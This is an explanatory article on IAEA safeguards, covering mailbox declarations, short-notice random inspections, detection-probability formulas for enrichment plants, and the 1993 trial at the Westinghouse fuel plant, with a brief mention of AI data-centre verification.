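# Mailbox declarations and short-notice random inspections, from nuclear fuel plants to AI data centres

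## Why inspectors combine advance declarations with surprise visits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in Vienna in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for weapons. In these checks, called safeguards, inspectors visit plants and measure uranium and plutonium to verify the operator's records. At plants where material comes and goes quickly, they can have the operator declare what each item contains soon after it arrives or leaves the production line, in a form that nobody can change later, and keep the item on site for a few days. Inspectors arrive on randomly chosen dates and measure some of the items they find. They call the store of declarations a mailbox and the visit a short-notice random inspection (SNRI). The idea comes from work on uranium enrichment plants in the early 1980s, and people designing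 checks on AI data centres have since proposed schemes based on the same logic.

### What a fuel plant has to account for

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), in which less than 20% of the uranium, and typically 3% to 5%, is the isotope uranium-235. The LEU arrives at the fuel fabrication plant as uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders. The plant converts it to uranium oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, bakes them hard, loads them into metal tubes to make fuel rods, and bundles the rods into assemblies for shipment to reactors. Many assemblies contain hundreds of rods and thousands of pellets, according to *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook on IAEA safeguards (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019).

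This process does not change the uranium's enrichment, so inspectors at a fuel plant worry only about uranium going missing, which they call diversion. LEU can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment, but a secret enrichment plant that starts from LEU can be smaller and harder to find than one that starts from natural uranium.

The IAEA measures missing uranium against a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary (2022) defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of contained uranium-235, which at 4% enrichment means almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), with 20% or more uranium-235, it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. These are planning figures, not thresholds below which a loss is acceptable. Some critics think they are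 far too high. Rosenthal and colleagues cite an estimate that a technically advanced state would need only 2.5 to 5 kg of HEU.

The accounting works like a bank statement. The opening stock, plus receipts and minus shipments, gives the amount the plant should now hold. About once a year the operator counts and weighs everything, and IAEA inspectors check the result. The time between two stocktakings is the material balance period, and the difference between the recorded and physical stock is the "material unaccounted for".

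At a plant that handles powder, this gap is almost never zero, because every measurement has an error and some uranium stays behind in the equipment. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.3% (one standard deviation) when a uranium fabrication plant closes its balance. For a plant that processes 500 tonnes of uranium at 4% enrichment in a year, that is 60 kg of uranium-235, not far short of a significant quantity.

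A cheating state can therefore keep honest books and hope that the loss passes for measurement error, or it can overstate what certain items contain so that the books balance. Inspectors can't detect falsified items from the declared figures alone. They have to measure the items and compare the results with the declaration. Mailbox declarations and random visits exist to make that comparison meaningful for items that are on site only briefly.

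### What scheduled visits miss

A stocktaking covers only what is in the plant on the day. The IAEA's 2017 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* notes that the flow through such a plant over a material balance period is often larger than the stock in process. An assembly finished in March and shipped in April will be gone by a December stocktaking, and will remain in the accounts only as a number under "shipments". If that number overstates the uranium-235 shipped by 9 kg, 9 kg can go missing and the accounts will still balance.

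Extra visits on a fixed timetable help less than one might expect, because at a large plant some items will nearly always arrive or leave between visits. An operator that knows the timetable knows which items those are and can falsify them without risk. Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994) argue in *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* that random visits are significantly more effective than the same number of scheduled visits that leave part of the flow uncovered, even when the chance of detecting a diversion is small. A thorough check of half the flow is of little use if the operator knows which half, because it can falsify items in the other half.

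An inspector who lived at the plant could watch everything. The IAEA's rules allow continuous inspection at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the agency does not have the staff to do this at plants that handle low-enriched uranium. Money was already tight when it began to consider short-notice random inspections for fuel plants, because its safeguards budget had not grown in real terms through the 1980s while its responsibilities had. The agency therefore needed to get most of what a resident inspector would provide from a few visits.

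### Three conditions for trusting a sample

Inspectors seldom measure everything, even at a stocktaking. They sort items into strata, which are groups of similar items whose contents the operator works out in the same way, such as all finished fuel assemblies or all full cylinders. Then they measure a random few from each stratum.

Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of a store with forty cans of plutonium, four of which the state has secretly emptied. An inspector who examines one can at random has a one in ten chance of finding an empty one. Examining eighteen raises the chance to just over 90%. The chance that an inspection reveals a violation of a given size is called the detection probability. Strictly, it is the chance that the sample includes a falsified item and that the instrument then shows the item is false. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 20% to 90%, depending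 on how sensitive the material is.

The forty cans stay put, though, and a year's production of fuel assemblies does not. Fishbone and colleagues list what must hold before a sample can support a conclusion about the whole flow:

1. Every item in the population must be available for selection.
2. The operator must declare what the items contain before it knows which ones the inspectors will check.
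3. The operator must not alter an item between learning of its selection and the measurement.

If all three hold and the measurements agree with the declarations, the IAEA can accept the declarations for the entire material balance period, including those for the many items no inspector saw.

Availability depends on residence time, the period for which a declared item must stay on site for checking. The IAEA draws its inspection dates from a longer list of possible dates, which must be close enough together that each item is present on at least one of them. If assemblies stay for three days after their declaration, the list needs a date at least every three days. Otherwise some assemblies would leave without any chance of being inspected. The actual visits can still be few. The IAEA glossary lists 100% coverage of domestic transfers as a feature of SNRIs, meaning that every transfer can be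 selected, although inspectors measure only a small share of them. The operator also needs floor space for items that it would otherwise have shipped or fed into the process.

**Prior declaration** is made through the mailbox, a secure store that holds the operator's statements and prevents later changes to them. The operator could email the data to the IAEA, but more often types it into an IAEA computer at the plant. For a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride at an enrichment plant, the entry gives the weight, enrichment, identification number and production date. Declaring items promptly matters as much as preventing changes, because an item that leaves before it is declared escapes verification. The IAEA design guide describes operators normally reporting receipts and shipments on the day they happen. An operator who makes an honest mistake can file a correction, but the original entry stays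 on record.

**No alteration after selection** is the least clear-cut of the three, and Fishbone and colleagues ask only for "adequate measures". In practice, inspectors go to the storage area soon after arrival, count the items, choose the sample, and put temporary seals on the chosen items until the instruments are ready, which may be the next day. Cameras can also help. A seal shows that somebody has opened an item but does not stop them from doing so. An adversary might also replace a seal with a copy, so the IAEA sometimes measures an item again even though its seal looks intact.

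### A false declaration, with and without the mailbox

Suppose a plant finishes a batch of four fuel assemblies every day, and each assembly should contain 18 kg of uranium-235. The operator declares each batch in the evening and must then hold it for three days. On the morning of day 14, the store holds batches 11, 12 and 13, twelve assemblies in all. Batches 1 to 10 have already left.

The operator has falsified one assembly in batch 12. Half its rods are filled with depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, and placed in the middle of the bundle, where the outer rods screen them from a simple gamma-ray check. The declaration gives 18 kg of uranium-235, but the assembly holds about 9 kg. Nine such assemblies in a year would let the operator divert about 81 kg, more than a significant quantity.

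Without the mailbox, fraud can succeed even when the visit is a surprise, the sample is random and the measurement is right. Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced on day 14 and ask for the stock list. Before printing it, the operator changes the entry for the doctored assembly from 18 kg to 9 kg and adds the other 9 kg to the figure for scrap, which is hard to measure. The inspectors randomly pick that assembly and put a neutron detector around it, which measures the uranium-235 in the whole bundle. They get 9 kg, which matches the list. After they leave, the operator changes the entry back to 18 kg before the assembly ships.

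With the mailbox, the figure of 18 kg has been on record since the evening of day 12. The inspectors take out the declarations, work out which items should still be in the store, and draw three of the twelve to measure. If the doctored assembly is among them, the instrument gives 9 kg against a declared 18 kg, and nothing the operator writes on day 14 can remove the discrepancy. The measurement is the same as it was without the mailbox, and it exposes the lie only because the operator had to commit to a figure before the visit.

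If inspectors visit during the three days a doctored assembly is in the store and draw three of the twelve assemblies at random, they have a one in four chance of picking it. A few visits a year will therefore rarely catch a given fraud. But the operator needs to doctor nine assemblies, and each time it must decide what to declare without knowing whether inspectors will come.

The method also depends on residence time, the period a batch stays at the plant before it is shipped. If the operator could ship batch 12 on the evening of day 12, inspectors would have no assembly left to compare with the false figure in the mailbox.

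### How much surprise the scheme needs

The IAEA glossary distinguishes between unannounced inspections, random inspections and short-notice random inspections (SNRIs). In an unannounced inspection, the state gets no notice before the inspectors arrive. A random inspection takes place on a randomly chosen date. An SNRI is random and also comes with short notice or none. Both properties matter because an operator can prepare for a random inspection if it learns the date a month ahead, and for an unannounced one if it always falls on the first Monday of the quarter.

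Surprise visits can also be used to catch an operator in the act, for instance while it makes HEU in a plant that has declared only LEU. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that this always works. Border formalities or delays at the gate may give a plant time to hide the evidence, and airlines pass on passenger lists, so a government may know that an inspector is coming before the plane lands. Some plants are also far from any airport. Surprise is easier in Canada and Japan, where the IAEA has field offices, and in much of Europe, where inspectors can travel freely.

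Checking flows with a mailbox depends less on perfect secrecy, though it still needs some. Suppose that, in the example above, word of the visit leaks on the morning of day 13. The operator can no longer take back the 18 kg it declared for the doctored assembly, but it might still make the figure true by swapping in a genuine assembly before the inspectors arrive. The warning therefore has to be shorter than the time the operator would need to correct the discrepancy, which depends on the plant and the spare material it has on hand.

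Some of that spare material could come from another plant in the same country. The two plants might lend each other assemblies so that inspectors count the same ones twice. The IAEA's older solution was to inspect both plants at about the same time. At fuel fabrication plants, SNRIs can replace these paired visits.

A cylinder that the operator never declares is harder to detect than one declared falsely, because the mailbox holds no false figure for a measurement to contradict. Inspectors may notice a cylinder on the floor that is missing from the list, but only if it is still there when they arrive. Otherwise they have to compare the plant's reported receipts with its suppliers' reported shipments.

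## Calculating how many visits are enough at an enrichment plant

Random visits save effort only if a few a year give a worthwhile chance of catching a fraud. The number the IAEA needs depends on how long the operator holds each item, how many items it would have to falsify and how many the inspectors measure. *Approach to IAEA Material-Balance Verification with Intermittent Inspection* (Gordon and Sanborn, 1984), from Brookhaven National Laboratory, works out this relation for a uranium enrichment plant. Gordon and two colleagues later extended it to uranium that the operator never declares.

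### Inspecting a centrifuge plant

A gas centrifuge plant passes uranium hexafluoride gas through linked groups of fast-spinning centrifuges, called cascades, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. The gas comes from feed cylinders. The plant collects the product, which has more uranium-235 than the feed, in one set of cylinders and the tails, which have less, in another. Engineers state a plant's capacity in tonnes of separative work, a measure of how much enriching it can do.

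*Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) lists the yearly flows for plants of several sizes. Scaled to a plant that performs 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, its figures give about 1,850 tonnes of natural uranium going in and 147 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5% coming out. That product contains about 7,350 kg of uranium-235, or 98 significant quantities.

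The operator of such a plant could cheat by making HEU, diverting some of its declared LEU, or making extra LEU from undeclared feed. In November 1980 the countries with centrifuge technology, the IAEA and Euratom (the European nuclear inspectorate) set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to agree on how to inspect these plants. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) describes the difficulty of making inspections credible while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on the operator. The project reached agreement in March 1983.

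To detect HEU production, the parties agreed on limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA). Inspectors may ask to enter the cascade halls on a random date or during a routine visit, and the operator must let them in within two hours. For plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes, the project expected 4 to 12 such entries a year. To detect diversion of declared uranium, it expected another 12 to 15 routine visits a year outside the cascade halls. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) point out in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* that the project did not deal with undeclared feed.

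LFUA already used random timing, but only to look for HEU. Fishbone and colleagues credit L. M. Brenner with suggesting, in a private communication in 1983, that random visits be used to check flows of declared material. Gordon and Sanborn developed this suggestion into an analysis for a 1,100-tonne centrifuge plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. The plant was going to ship all its product and tails to American sites outside IAEA safeguards, so inspectors could have measured a cylinder only before it left. According to Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, the 1984 paper introduced the combination of mailbox and residence time.

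### Gordon and Sanborn's formula

Gordon and Sanborn calculated the detection probability for each stratum separately, which at an enrichment plant means feed, product or tails. The papers on this subject use the same letters for different things, so the formulas here share one set:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | Detection probability |
| V | Visits per year (on average) |
| R | Residence time, in days |
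| L | Length of one visit, in days |
| N | Cylinders in the stratum that pass through the plant in a year |
| F | Days needed to fill or empty one cylinder, equal to 365/N |
| d | Cylinders the operator must falsify to divert a significant quantity |
| G | Chance that inspectors select a falsified cylinder if one is on site when they come |

The formula is:

P = G × (V × F/365) × int[(R + (d − 1) × F + L)/F + 1]

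Here "int" means rounding down to a whole number. The formula treats possible inspection dates as F days apart, one for each new cylinder, and V × F/365 is the chance that the IAEA uses any given date. If the operator falsifies d cylinders in a row, the last part counts the dates on which inspectors could find at least one of them. The first cylinder stays for R days, and each further one extends the period by F days. The formula includes L because a visit of several days can begin before the first falsified cylinder appears and still catch it.

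For the 1,000-tonne plant, scaling the 2010 figures gives 106 product cylinders a year, or one every 3.4 days. Each holds about 69 kg of uranium-235, so the operator has to falsify two to divert 75 kg. If the IAEA makes 14 three-day visits a year and the operator holds every cylinder for 14 days, the expression in square brackets comes to 6.9, which rounds down to six possible dates. The IAEA uses each date with a probability of 14/106, or 13%. Six times 14/106 is 79%, so a detection probability of 50% requires G to be about 63%. That fits the 2006 study, in which G lay mostly between 60% and 80%.

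The 79% is an average number of visits, 0.79, rather than a probability, because two visits will sometimes fall within the same period, and the second adds less than the first. If the IAEA decides on each possible date independently, the chance that at least one visit succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.13 × 0.63)^6, or about 41%. The IAEA could get back to 50% by spacing its visits so that they never overlap, but then after each visit the operator would know that no other would come for the next couple of weeks.

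### Nishimura's version

H. Nishimura, at the Japanese company Nuclear Fuel Industries, derived another formula in 2004. It counts the cylinders that inspectors come across. If m is the number on site at any time (N × R/365) and s the number that inspectors measure on each visit, then

P = 1 − [1 − (d/N) × (s/m)]^(m × V)

Over a year of visits, the inspectors find m × V cylinders. Each has a d/N chance of being false and an s/m chance of being measured. The expression in square brackets is the chance that one cylinder does not reveal the fraud, and raising it to the power m × V gives the chance that none does.

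In the example, product cylinders stay on site for 14 days, so about four are there at a time. The detection probability is 55% if inspectors measure three of the four on each of 14 visits, and 41% if they measure two. Gordon and Sanborn's formula gives 59% when inspectors have a three in four chance of picking the false cylinder. Boyer, Gordon and Jo also found that the two methods gave similar results for the plans they compared.

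In Nishimura's formula, m nearly cancels out when falsified cylinders are rare, and the detection probability depends almost entirely on how many cylinders the inspectors measure in a year. A longer residence time lets inspectors measure more cylinders on each visit, but it does not make any single measurement more effective. If cylinders stayed only three or four days, inspectors would usually find one product cylinder on site, and 14 visits could yield no more than about 14 measurements.

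### How many cylinders to measure

To turn a target probability into a number of measurements, the IAEA uses

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where n is the sample size, N the number of items in the stratum, d the number of falsified items and β the accepted chance of missing all of them. It follows from a simple approximation. If inspectors measure a fraction n/N of the items, they miss any one falsified item with probability 1 − n/N and all d of them with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. For the earlier example of forty cans, with a 10% accepted chance of failure, it gives 17.5, hence the eighteen cans.

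The IAEA gets d by dividing 75 kg by the average amount of uranium-235 in an item and rounding up. At the 1,000-tonne plant, d is two for feed cylinders, two for product cylinders and three for tails cylinders. With β at 50%, the inspectors would have to measure 68 of 230 feed cylinders, 32 of 106 product cylinders and 44 of 212 tails cylinders a year, 144 in all.

These numbers are enough only if every cylinder is available for selection. When visits are random, inspectors may not be there at the right time, so they have to measure more of the cylinders they find. With G at 63%, β falls to 37% and the product sample rises from 32 to 42 cylinders a year, or three on each of 14 visits.

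Boyer, Gordon and Jo came to the same conclusion for the plant as a whole. Both random schemes needed more non-destructive measurements than the inspection regime of the time, but almost the same number of samples for laboratory analysis. In a non-destructive measurement, an inspector holds a gamma-ray detector to the cylinder, which takes less of the inspector's time than drawing a sample. Laboratory results are also slow and expensive, so the three thought the extra measurements would have little effect on the IAEA's resources.

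### Visits against days in storage

The 2006 study compared four plans for a 1,000-tonne plant, each designed to have a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 within a year. The last two columns come from multiplication.

| Visits a year | Residence time (days) | Length of a visit (days) | Days of inspection a year | Visits × residence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 5 | 30 | 192 |
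| 10 | 20 | 3 | 30 | 200 |
| 14 | 14 | 3 | 42 | 196 |
| 18 | 11 | 2 | 36 | 198 |

The number of visits times the residence time is always close to 200, so if the IAEA halves its visits, the operator has to keep its cylinders about twice as long. The total time inspectors spend at the plant changes less, and not in a regular way, because rarer visits were assumed to last longer.

At the time, the IAEA made eleven scheduled visits a year plus one for the annual stocktaking, and operators held cylinders for about 30 days. The random plans with ten or more visits all shorten that holding time. Boyer, Gordon and Jo thought that operators probably wouldn't accept the wait under a six-visit plan, and that eighteen visits would mean more trips than the IAEA wanted to make. They judged that ten to fourteen would be acceptable to both.

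Whether this reduces the number of trips depends on which visits are counted. Fourteen random visits and a stocktaking make fifteen trips, three more than the twelve scheduled ones. But the IAEA was also making 6 to 10 LFUA visits outside the schedule, and the paper puts the total at up to 17 to 21 trips a year. Inspectors on a random visit could also enter the cascade halls, so one trip would serve both purposes. Operators sometimes asked for extra inspections so that they could ship fuel to a customer on time, and a 14-day wait might make those unnecessary. Even so, the paper claims only better detection for "equivalent or not much more inspection effort".

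### Production that never enters the books

All these calculations are about false declarations. An operator could also produce extra LEU without changing its declarations, by connecting an undeclared cylinder of natural uranium to the cascades, collecting the product and tails in other undeclared cylinders, and taking all the cylinders away. The accounts would still balance. According to Boyer, Gordon and Jo, the IAEA only began to address this problem in earnest at a meeting in April 2005, and its 17 to 21 visits a year gave it no means of detecting such production.

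Undeclared cylinders are easiest to spot while they are connected to the process. For the material balance, the accounting staff can enter each cylinder's final weight and enrichment once a day, but inspectors looking for an extra cylinder have to know what should be connected when they walk in. The study therefore proposed a second kind of declaration, in which the operator would enter, almost in real time, each cylinder's identification number, the station where it is connected, its full and empty weights, its nominal enrichment, and the times of connection and disconnection. A cylinder at a station that the mailbox shows as vacant would then be evidence of a violation.

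After inspectors announce themselves at the gate, an operator could disconnect a cylinder and wheel it away before they reach the stations. The paper proposed using cameras to cover this gap. The IAEA could switch them on when the visit begins, or let them run all the time and compare the number of connected cylinders with the declarations every day. Cameras might also record unusual maintenance work around the stations, a sign that somebody was feeding uranium into the plant by another route.

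The calculation is for an operator that has understated its capacity by 20% and uses the hidden part for undeclared production. This would yield 4.08 kg of uranium-235 a day, so a significant quantity would take 18.4 days, rounded up to 19. The operator is also assumed to stop during the annual stocktaking, when it knows that inspectors will be there for about 14 days, which leaves 351 days a year for undeclared production.

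A visit on a random day therefore has a 19/351 chance, about 5.4%, of finding the undeclared cylinders. It misses them with a probability of 94.6%, and thirteen visits all miss them with a probability of 0.946^13, or 48.5%. The detection probability is

1 − (1 − 19/351)^13 = 51%

Twelve visits would give just under 49%, so thirteen is the smallest number that meets the 50% goal. This is also why the study proposed 14 random visits, although six would have been enough for the declared cylinders if the operator had accepted a 32-day wait.

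An operator that uses less of its plant for cheating needs more days to produce the same 75 kg, and its undeclared cylinders are exposed for longer. The same formula gives these results for other shares of the plant's capacity:

| Share used for undeclared production | Days to produce 75 kg | Visits needed for 50% | Detection probability with 13 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | 3 | 95% |
| 10% | 37 | 7 | 76% |
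| 20% | 19 | 13 | 51% |
| 40% | 10 | 24 | 31% |
| 100% | 4 | 61 | 14% |

The choice of 20% therefore determines the result. Boyer and his co-authors considered it unlikely that an operator would use its whole plant for undeclared production. That seems reasonable for a plant with customers waiting for deliveries, but a state in a hurry might accept delaying them.

The formula also assumes that a visit on the right day will succeed. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (2021), by Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, including IAEA and Euratom staff, reports that uranium hexafluoride cylinders do not yet have unique identification, so a check on feed stations can confirm only that the number of connected cylinders matches the mailbox. An operator that connected an undeclared cylinder in place of a declared one would pass this check.

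The IAEA nevertheless took up the main idea. By 2010, according to Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, it was introducing a model approach for centrifuge plants that used random inspections and mailbox declarations to detect undeclared LEU production.

### Uneven flows

The 1984 formula describes a plant that fills cylinders at a steady rate and keeps each one for the agreed time. Boyer, Gordon and Jo simplified further by assuming that only one feed station, one product station and one tails station were in use at a time. Real plants, however, receive cylinders by the truckload and ship them when a customer is ready.

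*Some Remarks Relating to Short Notice Random Inspection (SNRI)* (Murphey, Emeigh and Lessler, 1991) considers other operating conditions. According to Sanborn and Lu's summary, it warns that a plant may not achieve the residence times on which the detection probability depends, and that inspectors must allow for an operator substituting one item for another. Field trials later confirmed the concern about residence times.

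The average residence time is little help here, because the operator chooses which cylinders to falsify. Suppose the IAEA makes 14 visits a year on independent random days, and most cylinders stay for 14 days but a few leave after two. The probability that at least one visit begins during a cylinder's stay is 42% for a 14-day stay and 7% for a two-day stay. An operator that knows in advance which cylinders will leave early will make its false declarations about those, and they are too few to change the average much.

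In *Detection Probabilities for Random Inspection in Variable Flow Situations*, Lu, Teichmann and Lu (1994) used realistic schedules of receipts and shipments instead of a single residence time. They calculated the detection probabilities that various random schemes could achieve with different numbers of visits and amounts of work, and compared them with existing inspection practice. They applied the method mainly to fuel fabrication plants. It lets the IAEA plan around how long material actually stays at a plant, including short stays.

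The sample-size formula has a similar weakness, because it treats all items in a stratum as holding the same amount. *Consequences of Non-Zero Item Variability on the IAEA's Inspection Sampling Plans* considers an operator that empties as few items as possible when the amounts vary. At the 1,000-tonne plant, product cylinders hold 69 kg on average, so the operator would need to empty two to get 75 kg. If one were 9% fuller than average, it would hold 75 kg by itself. Inspectors would then have to measure 53 of the 106 cylinders for a 50% chance of catching the false one, instead of the 32 that are enough when two are false.

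### Are random dates always better?

Experts have disagreed about how much randomness adds. Sanborn and Lu describe two studies of the same hypothetical case, in which an inspector can visit a spent fuel store at the start of any month, but only four times a year. Canty and Avenhaus found in 1991 that random visits would detect a theft sooner, on average, than evenly spaced ones, but Sanborn found in 1992 that for a wide range of strategies the inspector could not do better than evenly spaced visits.

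The studies differ in what the thief knows. In the first, he must choose the date of his theft before the year begins. In Sanborn's, he can decide during the year, so he can wait until an inspector has just left or, better still for him, until all four visits have been used. An inspectorate can prevent him from waiting out the visits by not fixing their number. Sanborn and Lu report that, when the aim is to detect a diversion within a set time, the best plan is to divide the year into periods of that length and inspect at the end of each with a fixed probability. The chance of an inspection at the end of the next period is then the same however many visits there have been.

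In the spent fuel example, the evidence stays in place, so any later inspection will probably find it. At an enrichment plant, the evidence leaves when the operator ships the falsely declared cylinder. Evenly spaced visits cover every cylinder only if the operator holds each one until the next visit, so the IAEA needs random dates to shorten the holding time without adding visits.

*Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) models how likely inspectors are to detect misuse while signs of it remain at the plant. It compares several ways of drawing random inspection dates and recommends the one with the highest detection probability for the plant in question, unless the inspectorate has other constraints, such as a limit on visits.

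Random visits also tend to take less work in total than scheduled ones, because inspectors travel and set up their instruments fewer times. Lu and Teichmann showed in *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* that an inspectorate can reach the same overall detection probability with a smaller number of thorough visits on random dates as with many superficial visits on a timetable.

### Imperfect measurements

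Nishimura's full formula also includes q, the chance that an instrument exposes a falsified cylinder when inspectors measure it. Boyer, Gordon and Jo set q to 1. As they print the formula, a lower q would raise the detection probability, which can't be right. A sensible correction is to multiply s/m by q. If the instrument exposes only 80% of falsified cylinders, measuring three of four cylinders on 14 visits then gives a detection probability of 47% instead of 55%.

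A q of 1 is reasonable for an empty cylinder, and the 2006 calculations assumed that the operator falsifies a cylinder's entire contents. But the operator might prefer to take a little from many cylinders. The IAEA's target values, which Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues reproduce, give an idea of how much inspectors could miss. For gamma-ray measurements, the random error is 4% and the systematic error 2% for product cylinders, compared with 20% and 15% for tails. For a laboratory sample of product, both errors are 0.1%.

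If the operator took 1% of the uranium-235 from every product cylinder of the 1,000-tonne plant, it would have almost 75 kg after a year. Gamma-ray measurements could not reliably detect a 1% shortfall in a cylinder, but laboratory analysis could. Because all 106 cylinders would contain less than declared, inspectors would need only one sample under the sample-size formula. When an operator spreads a diversion across more cylinders, inspectors need more precise instruments but can measure fewer cylinders, so a sampling plan combines many quick measurements with a smaller number of precise ones.

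Weighing is more precise than either method, with errors of 0.05%, but it does not identify what is in the cylinder. Vial and colleagues point out that it works only if inspectors know the weight of the empty cylinder and the contents are all uranium hexafluoride.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, modelled inspections as a game between the inspector and the operator to study how timing and measurement interact. They found that the best inspection strategy is easy to guess when inspections always detect a violation, but not when they sometimes miss one. They also found that an inspectorate can reach the same expected time to detection with a few reliable inspections or with more, less reliable ones.

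### Large plants

In the 2006 example, cheating is slow enough that about one visit a month has an even chance of catching it. Newer plants are much bigger. At a 9,000-tonne plant, 20% of the capacity could produce 75 kg of uranium-235 in LEU in about two days, and under the formula for undeclared production, inspectors would then need to make more than a hundred visits a year. They would also need to take more measurements. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues calculate that a 50% detection probability at a plant this size would require about 1,280 measurements a year, including about 350 laboratory samples, and they call the time and effort for the samples prohibitive.

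They reach a similar conclusion about HEU, arguing that unannounced visits are workable only if the operator needs 20 to 30 days to make a significant quantity, which is probable only at small plants. In the larger, 4,000-tonne reference plant that Goldston, Walker and Glaser describe in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, an operator that suitably reconfigured a single 500-tonne unit could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month, or about one every two days. Thirteen random visits a year would have a 7% chance of falling within a given two-day period.

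At the Georges Besse II plant in southern France, one of the largest in the world, the IAEA and Euratom now use continuous measurement instead. Vial and colleagues describe the system, which the IAEA has used since November 2020. Every feed and withdrawal station has scales that weigh the cylinder while it empties or fills. Every ten minutes, the readings go to a server in the inspectors' custody, along with enrichment data from the plant's own instruments. Software checks whether the uranium going in equals the uranium coming out. If the plant used an undeclared feed cylinder, the scales would record it getting lighter as it emptied, and the records would show more uranium entering the plant than the declared cylinders held.

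The server works like a mailbox, but its entries come from scales and instruments instead of being typed in by an operator. The inspectorates no longer need monthly visits, and the operator no longer has to hold cylinders for them. The IAEA has cut its inspection person-days at the plant by 60%, while Euratom's have stayed the same. LFUA visits continue because inspectors still have to confirm that the data collected in their absence are genuine. The readings come from the operator's own equipment, and protecting both sides' computers took considerable work and money.

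Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues calculated that if a continuous system at a 9,000-tonne plant lost its data for a week, 19 product cylinders holding more than 16 significant quantities could pass through unverified. They proposed that the operator hold its cylinders until the IAEA confirmed that the data were in order, so that inspectors could still go and measure the cylinders.

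## The 1993 trial at the Westinghouse fuel plant

The calculations for enrichment plants assume that an operator files its declarations promptly and then holds each item for the agreed time. In 1993 the IAEA tried this for six months at a fuel fabrication plant in Columbia, South Carolina, where Westinghouse Electric Corporation made fuel assemblies from uranium hexafluoride. The declarations and the surprise visits worked well, but Westinghouse often packed assemblies for shipment sooner than planned. The plant still operates and is licensed until 2062, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Westinghouse*.

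The IAEA had already tried random visits in 1989 and 1990 at another American fuel plant, owned by General Electric. Sanborn and Lu write that inspectors gave two hours' notice, then measured uranium hexafluoride coming in and powder and pellets going out. They couldn't measure complete assemblies, so they measured fuel rods and tried to follow them into the assemblies. According to the report on that trial, the IAEA had not met all the conditions for short-notice random inspections and so could not verify the whole flow. One thing missing was a mailbox, which the Westinghouse trial added.

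The United States has nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections of its civil plants voluntarily. Westinghouse was a willing partner, and three of its employees co-wrote the 1994 summary of the trial with IAEA and Brookhaven staff. The trial could therefore show whether the routine suited a busy plant, but not how well it would work against an operator determined to cheat. By agreement, the trial covered only incoming cylinders and finished assemblies, which make up by far the largest part of the transfers the IAEA has to verify at a fuel plant. It left out scrap, where the cheating operator in the earlier example hid 9 kg of uranium-235.

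### Declarations by diskette and fax

The mailbox was an ordinary desktop computer, sealed with its keyboard inside an aluminium box. The box had one opening for a floppy disk drive and another for the power and monitor cables. Westinghouse staff could add data on a diskette, but they would have had to break the seal to edit what was already there.

Every working day, an employee switched on the computer, a program started automatically, and the employee inserted a diskette with the latest changes in stock. A later mailbox reused much of the Westinghouse software but worked without a keyboard, as Aronson and Gordon (2000) explain in *The "Mailbox" Computer System for the IAEA Verification Experiment on HEU Downblending*. When it started, the screen showed "Are you an inspector?" If nobody typed "y" within five seconds, the program prompted for the operator's diskette. Only inspectors could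 answer, because only they could open the box and connect a keyboard.

Westinghouse also sent its declarations to Vienna by fax. The operator could not take back a fax once it had arrived, so a later change to the data in the computer would have left a mismatch with the fax. The computer gave inspectors a file that they could process at the plant. Fishbone and colleagues report that both routes worked well.

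The declarations covered four kinds of event:

| Event | Uranium hexafluoride cylinders | Fuel assemblies |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | The cylinder arrives at the plant | The plant finishes the assembly |
| Change | The operator amends the accounting data | The operator amends the accounting data |
| Death | The operator connects the cylinder to the process | The operator packs the assembly |
| Shipment | Not used | The assembly leaves the plant |

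Once Westinghouse packed an assembly, the time available for checking it ended and the assembly had "died". It might still be on the site, but inspectors can't easily measure an assembly in its shipping container.

For each event, Westinghouse entered the date, the item's identification and the accounting data. The computer automatically added the date of entry, so the operator could not make a late declaration look prompt. Over the six months, the mailbox recorded about 2,700 transactions involving about 1,000 assemblies. That is nearly three per assembly, as expected if most went through birth, death and shipment during the trial.

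### From the gate to the measurement

IAEA inspectors made eight visits between March and August 1993, each lasting two or three days. They gave no notice and took great care to keep the dates secret. They usually came straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office, as Fishbone and colleagues note in a 1995 conference paper.

On arrival, the inspectors asked for the plant's current stock list, which took Westinghouse an average of an hour and a quarter to produce. They also opened the mailbox, took out the keyboard, copied all the entries made since the previous visit, and resealed the box.

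Next, the inspectors loaded the entries into a portable computer. Its software used the stock they had established on the previous visit and the declared events to calculate what should now be at the plant. It also highlighted the items still within their planned residence time, and the inspectors randomly chose several of these to measure.

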